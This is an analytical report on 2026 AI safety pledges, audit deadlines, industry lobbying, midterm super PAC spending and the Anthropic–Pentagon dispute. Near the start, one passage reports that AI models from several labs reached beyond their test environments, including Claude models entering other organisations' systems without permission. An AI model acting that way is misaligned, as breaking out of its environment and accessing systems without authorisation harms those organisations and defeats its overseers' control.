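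- *Controls* that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from breaking into other systems.
- *An internal team* that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
- *An outside auditor or evaluator* that assesses the controls independently.
- *A committee of independent directors* that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company acts on them.

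The concern about break-ins was topical because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission.

This structure resembles the way a bank checks its own risks. Its main strength is that bad news can reach the board without going through the managers who want to launch a product. The signers also agreed to meet regularly to develop common safety standards. However, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had already promised them. OpenAI has had a safety committee since 2024, and Anthropic had announced its outside evaluators 17 days earlier.

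Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the dangers. The signers accepted in the text that it might "over time" make sense to turn the steps into law.

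The accord originally had no timetable. In October, Trump created a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force adopted a charter about ten days later (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December it met the six companies and agreed the dates below (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*; White House statement, as summarised by Stan).

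| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aimed to hold a meeting of independent directors to review compliance |

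The dates make the accord easier to check, since journalists can ask on 1 January whether each company has an auditor and who it is. But a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing the work. Companies say only that they "will aim" to hold the board meeting. The auditor reports to the directors, and the published commitments do not require a company to tell the public what the auditor found.

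Ferguson's role adds a possible sanction, because the FTC can take action against companies that mislead consumers. A company that advertised its outside audit while preventing the auditor from working might be doing so. The FTC is not known to have brought such a case over any of the pledges AI companies have made to governments since 2023.

### The Paris Call

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. France and Canada were among the countries, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web, the signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

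Google does not appear to have publicly explained why it did not join the pledge. The burden probably did not deter it, because it had already accepted stricter duties on testing and incidents when it signed the European code. It may have preferred not to join a pledge that the American government had declined, though its two main rivals joined anyway. By not joining, Google missed an easy opportunity to reassure governments.

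| | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | EU code 2025 | White House Accord 2026 | Paris Call 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Meta turned down the European code, which is tied to a law with large fines, but a year later it drafted the American accord, which carries no fines. Governments face a trade-off because the companies that most need strict commitments may refuse to make them. The EU partly avoided this problem because the AI Act applies to Meta whether or not it signs the code.

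### What other scorecards measure

Outside groups also grade companies on safety in general. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got a D or lower. The highest grade for plans to control AI far more capable than people was a D.

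For these grades, the experts judged whether a company's precautions were good enough, while the White House study looked at whether companies had kept their promises. A company can keep every promise and still get a D if its promises were modest. The institute also campaigns for tighter limits on AI, and reviewers who were less worried might have graded more generously. The ranking of the companies is probably more reliable than the letter grades.

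The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores developers on how much they disclose about topics such as training data, computing power and the effects of their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but this overstates any real decline because the 2025 index used more demanding indicators and assessed a somewhat different group of companies. A company can be very open about its models without having set out when it would refuse to release one. IBM came first with 95 but was not on METR's list of Seoul signers with a published safety framework.

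All three exercises depend mainly on what companies choose to reveal, which gives labs a reason to reveal less. Suppose one lab tests for 20 dangers and publishes five embarrassing results, while another tests for five dangers and publishes only the fact that it tests. A careless scorer could rank the second lab higher. Outside auditors could correct this by recording what a lab tested and what it left out, if they had the right to publish that record.

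### Deadlines, outside checks and penalties

A promise is more likely to change what a company does if it has a deadline, someone outside the company can check it, and breaking it has consequences. The pledges differ a lot on all three.

| Promise | Deadline | Outside check | Cost of breaking it | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House 2023 | None | None | None specified | Average score a little over half |
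| Seoul 2024 | February 2025 for frameworks, none for openness about models | None | None specified | 12 of 20 with frameworks by March 2025, disputes over late safety reports |
| EU code 2025 | Yes, in days for accidents | AI Office | Fines under the AI Act | Mostly confidential |
| Testing agreements | Before release, with no fixed public timetable | Government institutes | None specified | Slow start, then published tests and fixed flaws |
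| June 2026 order | Up to 30 days before release to partners | NSA and other agencies | None specified, but officials have used export controls | Terms still secret in October |
| White House Accord 2026 | 31 December and 31 January | Auditors the companies choose | None specified | Not yet due |
| Paris Call 2026 | None | "Where appropriate" | None specified | Too recent to judge |

Of the ways to get companies to keep their promises, deadlines have the best evidence. Companies rushed to publish frameworks before the Paris summit, and some then delayed safety reports that had no deadline. But companies mainly respond to a deadline with whatever they can finish in time, such as a document, and xAI met its deadline with a draft. Nobody has shown that companies with frameworks release safer models than they would have without them.

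The record of outside checks is encouraging, but it comes from easy conditions. CAISI found flaws in OpenAI's product that could have let a stranger take over customers' computers, and OpenAI fixed them at once, as any company would. A harder test would be if an institute found a danger with no quick fix a week before an important launch. The closest case is the 2024 testing of Claude's safeguards, in which the institutes found a weakness and Anthropic released the model, which was not then thought capable enough for the weakness to be catastrophic.

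Penalties are the hardest to assess. The European code has the strongest ones, but its results are mostly private and its enforcement began only in August 2026. The US government penalized Anthropic heavily in June, but not for breaking a promise. Keeping promises does not protect a company from that kind of penalty, so the unpredictable threat of one may make companies obey the government without making their promises more reliable.

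The promises also differ in difficulty, which further weakens the comparison. Publishing a framework is much easier than protecting weights from a foreign intelligence service, and a deadline would not have made protecting weights easy. Companies also seem to keep promises that benefit them even when there is no penalty for breaking them, as the testing agreements show.

On this evidence, the six signers of the White House Accord will probably have teams and auditors by the new year, and the quality of the audits will vary. The government buys a lot of AI, so it could raise that quality without waiting for Congress. It could refuse to buy a frontier model unless the company named its auditor, let the auditor publish a summary of its findings, and fixed the serious problems by an agreed date.

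## Where the companies oppose each other in politics

The companies that made joint promises to two presidents have worked against each other on the laws that might replace those promises. Most say they want safety rules, but they disagree about who should write them, which companies the rules should cover, and who should pay after an accident.

### State laws

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had written to him in August, asking California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already done both, so its proposal would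 have spared it most of the new duties.

Google and Microsoft belonged to the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group that lobbied against SB 53. Membership is weaker evidence of a company's position than a letter, because a company may disagree with its trade group on a particular bill. Membership also lets a company benefit from the group's opposition without having to defend it. OpenAI welcomed SB 53 and Meta called it a positive step after it became law, when they gave up nothing by praising it.

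New York's RAISE Act divided the companies until legislators softened it. The version they passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Anthropic's Jack Clark thought it was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who co-wrote it, replied that it did not apply to smaller companies. The AI Alliance, a group that Meta and IBM founded, also objected. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to smaller fines and to wording much closer to that of California's law. OpenAI and Anthropic then supported it.

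The two labs still disagreed more about liability. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would have shielded frontier developers from lawsuits over catastrophes if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill. Labs can agree on disclosure fairly easily because it requires little of them, but a liability shield could determine whether a lab or its victims pay billions of dollars.

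### Federal override of state laws

Technology companies often complain that each state could write its own rules. In March 2025, OpenAI and Google both asked the Trump administration for preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. That June, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were urging senators to ban state regulation of AI for ten years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against the ban in the New York Times, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1.

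| Company | SB 53 | Federal override of state laws in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Endorsed it before it became law | Opposed the ten-year ban and proposed a federal transparency standard |
| OpenAI | Asked for another way to comply, then welcomed the law | Wanted relief from state laws for companies that work with the federal government |
| Google | Belonged to a trade group that opposed it | Asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models |
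| Meta | Welcomed it after it became law | Lobbied for the ten-year ban |
| Microsoft | Belonged to a trade group that opposed it | Lobbied for the ten-year ban |

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan tried a narrower version in June 2026. Their draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden for three years state laws specifically about developing AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from groups representing industry, civil society and labour. The two representatives then developed their framework into the FRONTIER Act, and Lehane said in September that OpenAI supported it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor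 by mid-September.

### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that existed by December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- *The FRONTIER Act*, which Trahan has revised, is the least prescriptive. It would rely on independent organisations to verify models and would set no binding federal safety standards.
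- *The MONITOR Act*, from Senator Schiff, would also use independent verifiers but would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- *The SAFE AI Act*, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a lab's capabilities grow, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

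The SAFE and MONITOR texts were only days old, so the best guide to where the companies might stand is their earlier statements. Amodei's November essay comes closest to the SAFE AI Act, since he asked for embedded evaluators, speed limits and room for stricter state laws. The later, compulsory stage of Hassabis's July plan resembles the MONITOR Act, but he was describing his own proposal and did not commit Google to any bill.

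OpenAI's Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, and Microsoft made a similar proposal that month. Two years later, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. OpenAI supported the FRONTIER Act in September, but that does not mean it supports the revised bill, which Obernolte has not formally joined. Meta seems the least likely to support any of the three, because Zuckerberg opposes a federal standards body.

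Anthropic's position is also less clear than Amodei's essays suggest. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model, although Amodei had said in June that the government should be able to block such releases. A company might circulate a modest bill because it thinks a stronger one cannot pass. But lawmakers could reasonably conclude that the draft is what Anthropic is really offering and that the essays only describe what it hopes for.

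### Money in the 2026 midterms

People and companies with a stake in AI also funded opposing election campaigns. Much of the money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the network $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors. Public First, which has substantial backing from Anthropic, was set up to oppose Leading the Future and wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

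OpenAI says it is not involved in the midterms and that Brockman donates in a personal capacity, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. Many OpenAI employees evidently found that distinction unconvincing. Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million partly because of a revolt inside the company.

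Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the Public First network, which had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, noted that Anthropic forbids the nonprofit to spend the gift on elections, though Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. The restriction is weaker than it sounds, because if the gift pays for advocacy that the nonprofit would have funded anyway, it frees the same amount of other donors' money for campaigns.

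Meta put $65 million into four super PACs, its largest election investment to date, then took back $25 million over the summer. It described the refunds only as "adjustments", according to Anastasakos (2026), *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*.

Google's part was smaller. Google and Meta each gave $5 million to California Leads, a committee that supports candidates for state office (Piedmont Exedra, *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics*, 2026). Neither company answered when the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) asked about it. Google's known spending therefore put it on the same side as Meta, the company least willing to accept rules, while Hassabis was developing a plan for a national regulator.

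| Group | Main backers linked to AI | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | About $100 million at launch, just over $20 million left in November |
| Public First and its nonprofit | Anthropic, Amodei | More than $80 million raised by the nonprofit by June |
| Meta's super PACs | Meta | $65 million given, $25 million refunded |
| California Leads | Google, Meta | $5 million from each |

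Published totals differ because they measure different things. Stan cites a tracker that counted $79 million of spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts gifts from AI companies, executives and investors at over $180 million, including gifts to nonprofits and unspent money.

### What the money achieved

The most expensive fight was over Bores, who helped write the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future, a group OpenAI's president was funding, targeted him because of the act, which OpenAI had supported. It spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Their combined $23 million was well over a quarter of all AI spending on congressional seats. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on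 AI safety, so Leading the Future punished Bores for the act but did not get a nominee who opposed regulation.

Both networks had a good record in the primaries. By CNBC's count, 25 of Leading the Future's first 28 candidates had won, as had everyone Public First Action supported in 11 races except Bores. These results are weak evidence of influence if a group mostly backs candidates who would have won anyway. In late October, Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election.

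The general election went badly for both networks. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost. But Democrats won both houses of Congress and took seats that Republicans had held for decades (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*), so many of these candidates might have lost even without AI money.

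Public opinion about AI probably mattered more than the donations, though it is hard to say how much. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though more named corruption and the cost of living. Altman had already concluded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

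### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. By January 2026 it was in dispute with Anthropic over the company's refusal to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose and argued that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate. When Anthropic still refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled it a "supply-chain risk", a designation meant to keep military contractors from using products that might endanger national security.

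OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon shortly afterwards, according to Tech Digest. Altman had said OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits. He said the new contract ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, and he asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms. Within days he admitted the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI changed its wording.

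Google had less to negotiate. In February 2025 it had dropped its public promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and military staff had been using Gemini on the Pentagon's AI platform since December 2025.

Many employees at OpenAI and Google sided with Anthropic. In an open letter in late February, some of them warned that the Pentagon was trying to divide the labs by making each afraid that another would give in. Anthropic sued on 9 March. Fortune (2026) reported that within hours, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting it. They argued that the Pentagon could have ended the contract and hired another company instead, and that blacklisting a leading American lab would damage the country's competitiveness in AI. Microsoft, which sells to the Pentagon and had agreed to invest in Anthropic,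 also filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

In early rulings, a judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend a related order. In September the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

The case is hard to judge because OpenAI's decision has two plausible readings. If its contract really contained the same limits, OpenAI may have protected them better by signing than by leaving the work to a supplier that set no limits. But Anthropic lost its bargaining power once the Pentagon had another leading lab available. OpenAI could have said it would sign only after the Pentagon withdrew the blacklisting. That would have delayed the deal and perhaps lost OpenAI the contract, and two labs jointly refusing a customer would have raised antitrust concerns.

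### The June export controls

The government acted against Anthropic again on 12 June, when an export-control order from the Commerce Department led the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. The best-documented reactions from its rivals were practical. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6, and Hassabis published his plan for a regular procedure.

OpenAI and Google could have gained customers while Anthropic's models were unavailable, but the order also created a problem for them, because foreign customers who worry that Washington might cut off Claude overnight have the same reason to worry about ChatGPT and Gemini. Kahn noted that the British government began examining what would happen if the country lost access to leading AI models, partly because of the restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5. This shared risk helps explain why the competitors were soon praising each other's proposals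 for orderly testing.

### Sacks against Amodei

David Sacks's complaint about a "DMV for AI" was part of a longer dispute in which he accuses Anthropic of using fear of AI to achieve regulatory capture. The dispute intensified in August 2026 after the investor Gavin Baker said on Sacks's podcast that Amodei had predicted Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. An Anthropic executive called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not addressed the claim himself.

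In response to the charge of regulatory capture, Amodei said Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage, usually by exempting companies with low revenue, companies that spend little on training, or less capable models. SB 53, whose strictest duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, fits that description. He accepted that AI's need for so much computing power tends to concentrate economic power, but said rules could leave room for open-weight models. He also thought the public distrusted AI companies mainly because they had not delivered the benefits they promised, rather than because of his warnings about the risks.

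Sacks replied that a federal AI agency would make models wait for approval and put the United States at a disadvantage to China, which would not impose the same limits. He summed up the disagreement by saying Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while his own side considers it too powerful to centralise.

Amodei's exemptions, like the one in Hassabis's plan, protect start-ups but not developers of highly capable open models. Kahn answered the point about China by noting that some Chinese rules, such as those on labelling AI-generated content, are already stricter than American ones. But a testing agency might delay the release of a powerful model, which those rules would not do.

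Sacks's worry about queues is reasonable, but it is a weak argument against an agency, because the government held up Anthropic's models in June without having one.

### Effects on trust

Political fights could make the labs less willing to cooperate. An executive who thinks a rival's president is paying to defeat politicians friendly to the executive's lab may suspect that the rival's safety proposals are also a tactic. If the labs are in an assurance game, where each would go slowly if it trusted the other to do the same, enough suspicion of this kind will make both go fast.

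There is little direct evidence that political quarrels have damaged cooperation between the labs. Goddard (2026), in *Powerful AI Super PACs Are Dueling Over the Midterms*, quotes the New York Times on the "bad blood" between the super PACs, but the super PACs' staff do not run the labs. Bores lost his primary in June, and by late summer OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were discussing a joint standards body. OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon did not prevent those talks either. The talks might have started sooner or gone further without the quarrels, but nobody outside the companies can know. Any damage is more likely to show in coordinating the pace of development, where a lab has to rely on a rival's word, than in sharing information about a jailbreak.

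### Playing the labs against each other

There is better evidence that officials can exploit the divisions. The Pentagon could blacklist Anthropic because other labs were willing to supply it. In June, an order against one company was enough to get a concession from another. The labs face a prisoner's dilemma, because a lab that refuses alone loses the contract while the government still gets the technology. If every lab had the same limit and could be sure the others would keep it, each would risk much less by refusing.

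Officials can have this leverage without a hidden strategy, because an agency that wants the best terms will go to the supplier that offers them. A government that wanted stricter safety testing could use the same leverage to get it. In March it worked against a lab's safeguards, and in June it led to more caution about releases, though without published rules that anyone could check.

### More than one industry position

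Disagreement between the companies also gives lawmakers information that a united industry would withhold. When trade groups said SB 53 would harm innovation, the bill's supporters could point to a leading developer that was ready to comply. Anthropic's opposition to the Illinois liability bill showed legislators that a lab could do business without the protection OpenAI wanted. Employees also dissent, as they did in the Pentagon brief and the revolt over Brockman's donations.

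The two networks spent $23 million opposing each other over one seat in New York, which a single bloc would hardly have done. Campaign Legal Center nevertheless treats their donors as one small group, "Big AI", whose money drowns out everyone else. It is right that both networks give wealthy people with a stake in AI more access to politicians than ordinary voters have. Both also say they want a federal standard, and a lawmaker choosing between them might overlook options that neither would fund. But Anthropic did not buy agreement even from the candidate its allies supported. Hashim cites Bores among the critics of the company's draft bill, four months after those allies had spent about $15 million trying to elect him.
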